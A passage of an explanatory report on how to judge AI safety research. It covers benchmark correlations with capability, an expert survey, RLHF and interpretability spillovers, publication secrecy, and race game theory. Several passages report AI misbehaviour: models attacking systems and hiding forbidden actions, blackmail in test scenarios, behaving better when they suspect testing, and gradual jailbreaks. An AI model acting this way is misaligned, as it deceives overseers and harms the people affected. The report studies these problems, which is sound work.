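| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | −7.56 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

For test A, the squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A developer could probably do better on this test by making a more capable model. For test B, the squared differences add up to 32, so the correlation is 1 − 192/120, or −0.6. More capable models tend to do worse on test B, so a developer would have to do something else to improve its results.

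### Which safety benchmarks followed capability?

Ren and colleagues counted correlations under 40% as low. For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. These are some of the 2024 results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
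| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Copes with deliberately tricky sentences | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks people use to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
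| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Avoids seeking power in text games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" concluded that around half of safety benchmarks largely measure general capability and the computing power used in training. A company could raise its scores on these benchmarks by spending more on training and then advertise the result as progress on safety.

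Whether a safety measure also tracks capability can depend on the choice of metric. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. A model that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. But for each model, the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds p(1 − p) to the calibration error, where p is the share of right answers. The first model scores 0.24 and the second 0.09, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that good Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

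They argue from such results that people can't tell by reasoning alone which benchmarks will follow capability, and they call alignment theory a counterproductive guide to research. The second claim goes further than their evidence. They wrote the arguments for and against each research area themselves, and didn't ask any theorists to predict the correlations beforehand. They also skipped the arguments about weapons knowledge because they thought the negative correlation was obvious, so reasoning evidently works in some cases. They sensibly advise anyone who publishes a safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability, which takes little effort.

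### Do newer models give the same results?

The 2024 models were much weaker than today's, and all 26 chat models were publicly downloadable. When Ren and colleagues included OpenAI's GPT-4o in a version of the capability score, it scored clearly higher than the rest. None of the newer studies below repeats the whole analysis, but several test parts of it.

Recent evidence supports using a single score for capability. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) covers 421 models and finds that the first principal component accounts for 79.4% of the variation in their scores. Capability also still correlates with human preference. In 2024, its correlation with rank on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, was 62.1%. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of 70% across 69 models on the same website, now called LMArena, using a different capability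 measure.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They found that models' accuracy rankings on BBQ, a set of questions for detecting social bias, agreed more with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues had already found that scores on the part of BBQ in which the text gives the answer had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Companies releasing new models still often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

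Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models quite differently. A funder who learns that a project improved "bias" or "refusal" therefore needs to know which benchmark the researchers used.

The results for AI agents are less settled. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and judges whether each record is unsafe. If the score gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, its correlation with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, is 0.71. If the score counts only how many safe records the model calls safe, the correlation is 0.16. With only the first nine models, this second correlation was 0.85.

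Other patterns faded as Wang and colleagues added models. Among seven models, judging safe records correctly on R-Judge seemed to trade off against refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 among 18 models. In fictional scenarios that gave models a reason to blackmail someone or leak information, more capable models behaved worse, but the correlation weakened from −0.44 among 21 models to −0.16 among 40.

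Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, which is better than seven or nine, but eight of them were different sizes of one model, Qwen-1.5, so the 26 results weren't independent. Even with 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to almost 70%. It is therefore hard to separate low correlations from high ones, although chance is unlikely to explain figures around 80%.

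### What can't a correlation show?

People want AI to be truthful even if truthfulness improves with capability. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that if a safety property improves as models become more capable, safety researchers should work instead on problems that will persist or get worse.

This is good advice if capability will improve the property enough, but a correlation between rankings doesn't measure how much it will improve. Hendrycks and Mazeika count reliability in nines, so a 90% success rate is one nine and 99.99% is four. Suppose the success rate on a safety property rises from 90% to 99% as models get larger. The correlation with capability could be perfect, but the best model would still fail 10,000 times in a million decisions.

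A high correlation can also result from successful safety research. If a safety team found a good defence against jailbreaks and every developer added it to new models, resistance to jailbreaks would rise with capability, because the newest models are usually the most capable. But the defence would have caused the improvement. *The Price of Intelligence* reports a correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. *One Capability or Many?* adjusts for date before interpreting how benchmarks correlate, but the 2024 correlations don't include this adjustment.

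Ren and colleagues would treat the rising correlation in this example as a success and a reason for researchers to move on. But a funder who saw only the correlation couldn't tell whether safety work had caused it. Testing the same model with and without the new defence would tell her more. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant can isolate the effect of safety work, but they say researchers have often ignored rules of this kind. They prefer benchmarks that developers can't improve just by making models more capable. Their concern is a good reason to design better benchmarks, but anyone judging a single project should still insist on the comparison.

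A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark matters, as Ren and colleagues say. If researchers gave models safety scores by tossing coins, the correlation with capability would be close to zero. R-Judge has a less extreme version of this problem. Its main score combines how many of the unsafe records a model catches with how many of the records it flags are actually unsafe. A program that calls every record unsafe would get 0.690, more than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

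Strong negative correlations also need careful interpretation. WMDP tests models on knowledge that would help someone make weapons, and it counts wrong answers as safe. Ren and colleagues conclude that developers can't easily use it for safetywashing, since more capable models score worse. But a developer could get an excellent score with a tiny model that guesses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) explains that people may reasonably judge GPT-5 worse than the much weaker GPT-2, because only GPT-5 can help with weapon design. To find out whether a safety method works, researchers would have to compare equally capable models with and without it.

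The correlation between safety benchmark scores and general capability can change as models improve. ANLI contains sentences chosen because they fooled the leading language models of the time. Ren and colleagues think such benchmarks may once have measured something distinct from general performance but no longer do. They recommend rechecking correlations as new training methods come into use. Even regular checks may miss a danger that no existing model shows. If a future model behaves well only during tests, greater capability could both raise its score and make it more dangerous.

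### Asking experts before the work is done

Benchmarks can help people judge a finished project, but a funder has to choose before there are any results. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers which areas of AI reliability and security looked most promising. They invited 515 people, and 53 answered between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who gave their background worked in universities, and most of the rest for companies or non-profits.

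The survey divided the field into 105 areas. People rated only areas they knew, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), by responding to two statements:

- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk that AI kills more than 100 people or does more than $10 billion of economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

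O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. These areas scored highest, with the number of people who rated each in brackets.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
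| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Measuring and testing groups of agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |

The high rating for groups of agents looks right in hindsight, after the Hugging Face break-in. Some areas scored well on importance but badly on tractability, such as controlling access to AI systems, which got 4.75 and 2.75. A government with more than $10 million to spend might therefore want a different list.

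The exact ranking means little. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, its promise score would have fallen to 18.4 and it would have ranked sixth. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas with too few ratings. They also state that every area in their top 15 averaged at least 4 for both importance and tractability, but two had tractability scores of 3.86 and 3.50. They advise readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many.

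The choice of experts may also have affected the ratings. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written important papers in each area and asked them to rate areas they knew, so many were probably rating their own fields. Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, while theoretical research on how machine learning works ranked near the bottom. The experts may be right, but they were asked about measurable progress within two years, which favors people who build tests.

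An imperfect panel can still help a funder who would otherwise be guessing. A bigger problem is that the survey didn't ask about capability. Its importance rating covers how much harm a solution would prevent, but not what else the research might make possible. One respondent worried that the benefits of predicting new abilities could be offset by advances in capability with both helpful and harmful uses. Companies would like to know what a larger model will be able to do before they pay to train it. The survey's top area might therefore fail the 2022 test.

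The survey also had no rating for neglectedness, which Hendrycks and Mazeika consider alongside importance and tractability. An area could score close to 25 even if companies were about to do all the work themselves.

A later survey could describe specific projects and ask experts to predict how much each will change a named safety score and a capability score on the same model. Two years later, somebody could run both tests and find out which experts were right.

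## Have human-feedback training and interpretability helped safety more than capability?

Human-feedback training and interpretability research both began partly for safety. In human-feedback training, an AI learns from people's judgements of its behaviour. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network. Enough time has passed to compare their results with what supporters and critics expected. Critics say both have also made AI more powerful or more profitable.

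### Learning a reward from people

A programmer can easily write a reward for winning at chess, but not for scrambling an egg, and a rough attempt can lead to reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) offered a way round this problem, partly in response to concerns about misaligned AI. Researchers now call the method *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

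1. The AI acts in a game or simulation, and the researchers cut pairs of clips from its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches each pair and picks the better clip.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the clips that people prefer.
4. The AI learns by trial and error to earn higher scores from the reward model, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

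If two clips have scores r₁ and r₂, the estimated chance that a person will prefer the first is

e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

If two behaviours have equal scores, the estimated chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. If the first leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by three points, 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these estimates fit the choices people made. The reward model can then score behaviour that nobody has watched, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the AI did.

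Simulated robots trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well on eight tasks as robots trained on the true reward. On Atari games, which were harder, the AI had improved at most of the seven games after 5,500 comparisons, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert. Nobody knew how to write a reward for a backflip, but a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

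The experiments also gave an early warning that a reward model can miss part of the aim when people judge the AI only at the start of training. In Pong, the AI sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it batted the ball back and forth endlessly. People had to keep judging the AI as its behaviour changed.

### From backflips to chatbots

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used the method on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. About 40 contractors wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked its answers to other requests. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained GPT-3 to give answers that the reward model scored highly. They called the result InstructGPT.

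People preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples to follow. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. However, it was no less biased. It was better at following instructions, including bad ones, and wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be as biased as possible.

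This extra training took less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. This was good news for both safety researchers and people who wanted to sell language models.

A funder who relied on benchmarks could easily have missed InstructGPT's commercial value. At first the model did slightly worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests, and the researchers had to adjust the training to recover most of the loss. If the funder had subtracted capability gains on these benchmarks from safety gains, the project would have looked excellent. The checklist that Hendrycks and Mazeika published the same year would have been more useful, because it treats helping models follow clear instructions as a warning sign.

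### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on human-feedback training at OpenAI, says in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that he never expected the basic method to be enough. He thought people would struggle to judge the consequences of an AI's actions, and that an AI might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. He wanted to get the basic method working so that researchers could move on to harder methods, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought even the basic method was impractical because it relies on expensive human judgements.

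He still thinks this was the right plan. Researchers learn more about how human feedback will fail by building a system and studying its failures than by arguing about it. Many proposals for supervising stronger AI also need a reward model trained on scarce human judgements, so the early work supplied a part they could reuse.

Christiano also thinks the commercial effect was small, because developers could have got nearly the same results by training models to imitate good answers. He argues that if safety researchers had refused to make AI useful, people would have underestimated it for longer, then invested more suddenly when they noticed. He would rather growth start earlier and be slower, since he expects most of the valuable safety work to happen on systems that are close to being dangerous.

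Some of his forecasts were too optimistic. He had expected to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but the team completed its first such project in 2019. He also expected debate and similar methods to become effective with mid-sized versions of GPT-3, and later said his estimate of the model size needed was off by a factor of about 100.

### Did it start a race?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with human feedback, on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the site LessWrong, argued that most of ChatGPT's success came from human feedback, and that the chatbot had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He compared its effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capability.

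Habryka says he had been making this case for two years, which bears on whether the effects could have been foreseen. He recalls Christiano replying that if a lack of human-feedback training were holding back sales, more people who cared about capability would already be working on it. Habryka says he may be misremembering the details.

Christiano gives more of the credit to ChatGPT's free and simple interface, and to a stronger underlying model. The best available comparison is between two OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, trained to imitate highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, trained against a reward model. Christiano had seen tests in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two, so even that difference may not be due only to the reward model.

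Habryka's evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in February 2023. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without this kind of human feedback. If so, skipping the method left Microsoft with a product it could hardly sell. Another reader replied that Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly, noting that it repeated itself in ways that older models trained without the method did not.

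Christiano and Habryka ended up closer than they began. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised that year's investment in AI by 2 to 5%, and estimated that not releasing it would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go to companies aiming directly at AGI and draw in more competitors. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Christiano's wild guess was that his own work at OpenAI, including early language-model training, brought AGI a few days closer.

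Habryka's forecast about the commercial importance of human feedback seems to have been the better one. Imitation might have produced a decent chatbot, but OpenAI used human feedback because it worked better, and a modest improvement can decide whether a company is willing to release a product under its own name. Christiano's forecast about the method's technical limits has also held up well.

### What does human feedback secure in 2026?

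Human feedback is good at making a model polite, helpful and likely to refuse an obviously harmful request. It is less reliable when a wrong answer looks right, because people can reward only what they can judge. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it also hedged too much because they had told the contractors to reward humility. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so even a model that learned their preferences perfectly would have reproduced their disagreements.

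The problem is more serious now that AI agents work for hours on tasks that nobody watches closely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's model Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Human feedback didn't prevent this behaviour, though it may not have caused it, because developers now train models in many ways, including with automatic rewards for completing tasks.

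A model's good behavior in a short test is also weak evidence of how it will behave in a long task. According to a November 2026 Anthropic paper described in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, refusal rates and single-request tests may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A user can gradually change the context until the model gives an answer it would have refused at the start.

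### Why look inside a model?

If people can't always judge an AI by its behaviour, they might learn more from its internal workings. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) describes mechanistic interpretability as aiming to reverse-engineer a network's detailed computations, both to gain scientific understanding and to anticipate safety problems in stronger models. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, compared the goal to an MRI scan for AI. In 2025 he set the company a target of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027.

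Interpretability could also help people design stronger AI, because engineers who understand a machine can usually improve it. One much-discussed example began at Anthropic in 2022, when Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied *induction heads*, small circuits that help a model continue a pattern. If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and the word "Marie" appears again, the circuit finds the earlier "Marie" and makes the model more likely to predict "Curie" next. The team argued that these circuits account for much of a model's ability to learn from the text it is given.

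These circuits use *attention*, the part of a standard language model (a Transformer) that compares each piece of text with all the earlier ones. Attention is powerful but takes a lot of computation, because doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State-space models use less computation by carrying forward a running summary instead, but they had been worse at language.

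Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used research on induction heads to find a weakness in existing state-space models. They tested small models on recalling what had followed a special symbol and which value belonged to which key. The existing state-space models did badly, so the researchers designed a new layer, H3, to fix the weakness. H3 has a short memory for recent symbols and a long memory for stored ones, and it multiplies signals together to check whether a symbol matches an earlier one.

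They then tested larger models on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, and lower is better.

| Design | Recall after a symbol | Recall by key | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
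| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

By itself, H3 closed most of the gap with the Transformer. But Gated State Spaces, which had failed the exercises, did almost as well as H3 once the researchers added two attention layers to each. In that combined design, the insight from interpretability improved perplexity by only about 0.2 points.

### Where the idea went next

*Interpretability externalities case study*, a 2023 post about H3, treated the spillover as a serious concern but argued that this kind of design was unlikely to become the state of the art. A commenter added that, as far as he knew, no advance inspired by interpretability had stayed useful as models grew. Both judgements were reasonable then but seem less certain now.

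Tri Dao, who had worked on H3, later developed the state-space design Mamba with Albert Gu. *Mamba* (2023) includes a test on an induction-head exercise. A small model trained on sequences of 256 symbols solved it perfectly on sequences of more than a million. On a related copying exercise, the H3 arrangement scored 57%, but 99.7% with Mamba's new inner layer. So the largest gain on that exercise came from an idea that H3 didn't contain.

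Nvidia now uses Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, in large models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that the company kept only a few attention layers because attention has to read a record that grows with the text, while a Mamba-2 layer stores a summary of fixed size. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that a 550-billion-parameter model produced text five times faster than other leading open models at similar accuracy.

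A safety laboratory's research did influence a commercial model here, but interpretability deserves only a small part of the credit. State-space models came from other work, the key-and-value exercise predated the induction-head study, and Nvidia used several other methods to make its model fast. That study mainly helped researchers see what was missing from designs that use less computation.

There may be other examples of interpretability improving capability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, credits the long study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements" and calls for more research that uses analysis to build better models. A commenter on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024) doubted that anyone had yet used interpretability to make a major advance that wouldn't have happened anyway. They disagree partly about what to count,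 since the Stanford essay includes informal studies by engineers who were already trying to improve their models. Those studies provide little evidence about spillover from safety research.

### What has interpretability done for safety?

For several years, interpretability researchers promised more practical checks than they delivered, but this began to change in 2025. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release that year, the model sometimes said it thought it was being tested. The researchers found internal signals linked to this suspicion and suppressed them, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in certain tests. The ordinary test results had therefore made the model look slightly better behaved than it was, which would have been hard to establish from its answers alone.

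In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal numbers in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the numbers from that description. They rewarded descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so.

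The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the description is true or that people will understand it correctly. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods. They also ran a benchmark in which AI agents had to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that had access to the descriptions did better than agents that didn't, and could succeed even when they hadn't seen the model's training data.

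These tools may soon matter more, because people who rely on reading an AI's reasoning will miss whatever it no longer writes down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Anthropic's team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, where a central question is often what the model was thinking when it acted.

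Two interpretability teams have meanwhile narrowed their original goals. Lindsey's team used to focus on fully understanding a network's mechanisms but now prioritizes work that could help safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring whether its methods helped.

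The older ambition may still be achievable. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that networks are much easier to read than most researchers believed. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an early language model in 2023, and now estimates that about 70% of a sample have one main meaning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls this good work but warns that the new figures aren't directly comparable with the old one. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind points out that neurons with harmless meanings could still combine into a dangerous plan.

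So far interpretability has probably done more for safety than for capability. Companies have used it to find problems in models before release, while its best-documented contribution to a more capable design was small and indirect. If Cammarata is right, though, its effects on both could grow quickly.

### Should researchers publish what they find?

Nate Soares supports interpretability research but doesn't want all of it done in the open forever. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he encourages researchers to keep a finding private if it could significantly advance capability. He would let them share it within a network of people from several organisations who had promised not to use it to advance capability. He accepts that secrecy slows research, and says he mainly wants people to admit there is a trade-off.

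Some critics of open publication argue that capability will get most of the benefit from any general insight, because more people work on capability and its problems are easier. A reader of the H3 case study answered that this doesn't follow, because one more way to make AI stronger may add little if there are already many, while the first workable way to align it could be enormously valuable. This is a good reply, but it assumes that the insight is enough to make alignment work. Many insights will fall far short of that and could still soon save a capability team some computing power.

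Others think a general habit of secrecy would do more harm than good. Young researchers need to publish to build a career, outsiders can't check results they haven't seen, and universities are unlikely to build a field around private papers. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* would hold back a finding only with a specific reason to expect danger, as nuclear physicists once did. In 1940, at Szilard's urging, Fermi's group kept secret its measurement of how few neutrons pure graphite absorbs. German physicists got a discouraging result from their own graphite and concentrated on heavy water.

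Szilard could see how the graphite measurement would be used. It would have been much harder to foresee in March 2022 that research on induction heads would contribute to a new state-space layer by December. A rule that blocked publication of only clearly dangerous findings would almost certainly have allowed the induction-heads study. Any rule strict enough to block it would also have blocked much of the field's other work.

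A sensible compromise is to decide how to share findings based on their subject. Research on how a model represents a test, a lie or a forbidden goal is clearly useful for safety checks and less clearly useful for making models stronger. Research on how models learn efficiently interests every designer, so a laboratory has more reason to share it privately first. This rule would also get some cases wrong, but it would leave researchers free to publish tools like Anthropic's written descriptions, which the company released with its code so that others could test them.

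### The comparison nobody can make

Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had never developed human-feedback training or Anthropic had never studied induction heads. The comparisons between text-davinci-002 and 003, and between the two state-space designs with added attention, show roughly what a method contributed to a particular model, but not when someone else would have found the method or what investors would have done in the meantime.

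The evidence is mixed on whether safety researchers made a difference to the development of human-feedback training. Researchers had published similar methods by 2012, but nobody scaled them up to modern systems until a group with safety motives did so in 2017, which suggests the group mattered. Habryka said that before ChatGPT, the only laboratory besides OpenAI with its own version was Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff. He overlooked DeepMind, which had used human feedback for its chatbot Sparrow, but Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on that project, had come from the same OpenAI team. On the other hand, the method became much more valuable as language models improved, so companies with no interest in safety would have had more and more reason to try it.

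One critic told Christiano that his work on human feedback made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that harm has to be weighed against benefit. He is right on both points. Even if the research brought AGI forward by four weeks, the top of his range for ChatGPT, it shortened the dangerous period if it brought a solution to alignment forward by more than that. With Habryka's highest figure, the solution would have to come more than sixteen weeks sooner. Neither Christiano nor Habryka estimated how many weeks of alignment research the work had saved.

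## Can the order be kept when developers compete?

Habryka objected to ChatGPT partly because it set off a race between companies. In a race, a developer that waits for safety research may lose customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't. Even developers who believe that safety research should come first may go ahead without waiting for it, because they expect their rivals to.

### A race between two developers

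*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses payoff tables to set out the problem. It focuses mainly on countries, especially the United States and China, but much of the reasoning also applies to companies. Each developer either waits or races, where racing means putting speed ahead of almost everything else. These are the payoffs as people who favour racing see them, with A's first in each pair.

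| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by waiting. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers only rank the outcomes, so a 4 isn't necessarily twice as good as a 2.

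Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change the payoffs one at a time.

| Version | Both wait | Race alone | Wait alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race is more dangerous than people thought | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning is also worth less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation also brings extra benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first change makes a race worse for everyone but gives no one a reason to stop, since racing still yields 4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0. Warnings about danger would change a developer's choice only if they convinced the developer that a shared race is worse than losing. Someone who thinks a race will probably kill everybody might well believe that.

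The second change reflects doubts about how much the winner would gain. A country might need to be many steps ahead to dominate its rivals, and those rivals could steal its model or sabotage its data centres before it gained that lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing still never does worse than waiting, and it does better if the rival races.

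Only in the last version does waiting become the best reply to a rival who waits. Racing is still the best reply to a rival who races, so each side needs some confidence in the other. If p is the chance that B waits, and the payoffs are taken at face value, A should wait when

5p > 3p + (1 − p),

which means when p is above one third. If mutual waiting were worth only 3.5, p would have to be above two thirds. Much therefore depends on the rise from 3 to 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify it by what cooperation could bring, such as shared safety research and less risk of war, but it is a judgement, and someone who expects little from cooperation has no reason to accept it.

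A penalty for racing can also make waiting stable. In the original table, a penalty of more than 1 would make waiting the best reply to a rival who waits, and a penalty of more than 2 would make it best whatever the rival does. If inspectors caught only half of those who broke the agreement, the penalties would have to be twice as large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want countries to develop both inspection and enforcement, though they admit that few concrete proposals exist for enforcement strong enough to stop a major power.

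### How much does the prize for winning matter?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition to Gan's earlier model of a single laboratory. Three companies each choose a constant share of their computing power to put into capability research. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one company wins a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the prize over a given rival by about 1.08. A company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if all three were level.

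Let N be the number of companies, and let V be the amount by which the total danger would fall if they all delayed one more month. r is the monthly cost of getting profits later, κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain.

1. If one company delays by a month, the total danger falls by only V/N, because the others carry on.
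2. The delay costs that company r, plus κπ(N − 1)/N for its worse odds of winning.
3. The company therefore accepts the delay only if V is at least Nr + κπ(N − 1).

Gan sets r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. For three companies, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If one rule delayed all the companies together, nobody's odds would change and all of V would count, so they would gain from any delay with a V of at least 0.25%. A racing company will accept a month's delay only if it adds at least 33 times as much safety.

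| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| One rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

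One careful company can't achieve much of this alone. If it cut its capability research to 0.06%, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. By Gan's formulas, the company would finish about four years after its rivals and have roughly a 1% chance of winning the prize. Even if it kept capability research at 10%, it would finish about ten months behind, and its chance of winning would fall from 33% to about 19%. The chance of catastrophe would still be 68%.

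Gan also finds that companies would slow to the pace set by a common rule if they all published their capability findings at once, because nobody could get ahead. This is hard to reconcile with Soares's advice to keep such findings private. Gan points out that in practice companies publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals would also read what they publish.

These results depend on Gan's assumptions. He set the strength of the prize incentive so that racing companies would put exactly half of their computing power into capability research, which means the model can't show that the prize drives real companies. If he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the race looks less wasteful. A common rule would then lower the chance to 3.8%, and the hurdle for a racing company would be about seven times the hurdle under the rule. The companies in the model also ignore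 what they earn from customers in the meantime, so the model understates the cost of a delay of several years. It leaves out Chinese companies, which matter a great deal to people who favour racing.

### Does a race leave less safety research done?

Some people defend racing because safety researchers learn most from the strongest models, so slower progress would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that developers who race replace each model sooner, which leaves researchers less time to learn from it.

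Suppose researchers gain 1 unit of safety knowledge a month from a level 1 model, and the rate doubles with each level, reaching 8 units a month at level 4. Each level lasts 12 months at a slow pace and 6 months in a race.

| On reaching | Slow pace: month | Slow pace: knowledge | Race: month | Race: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
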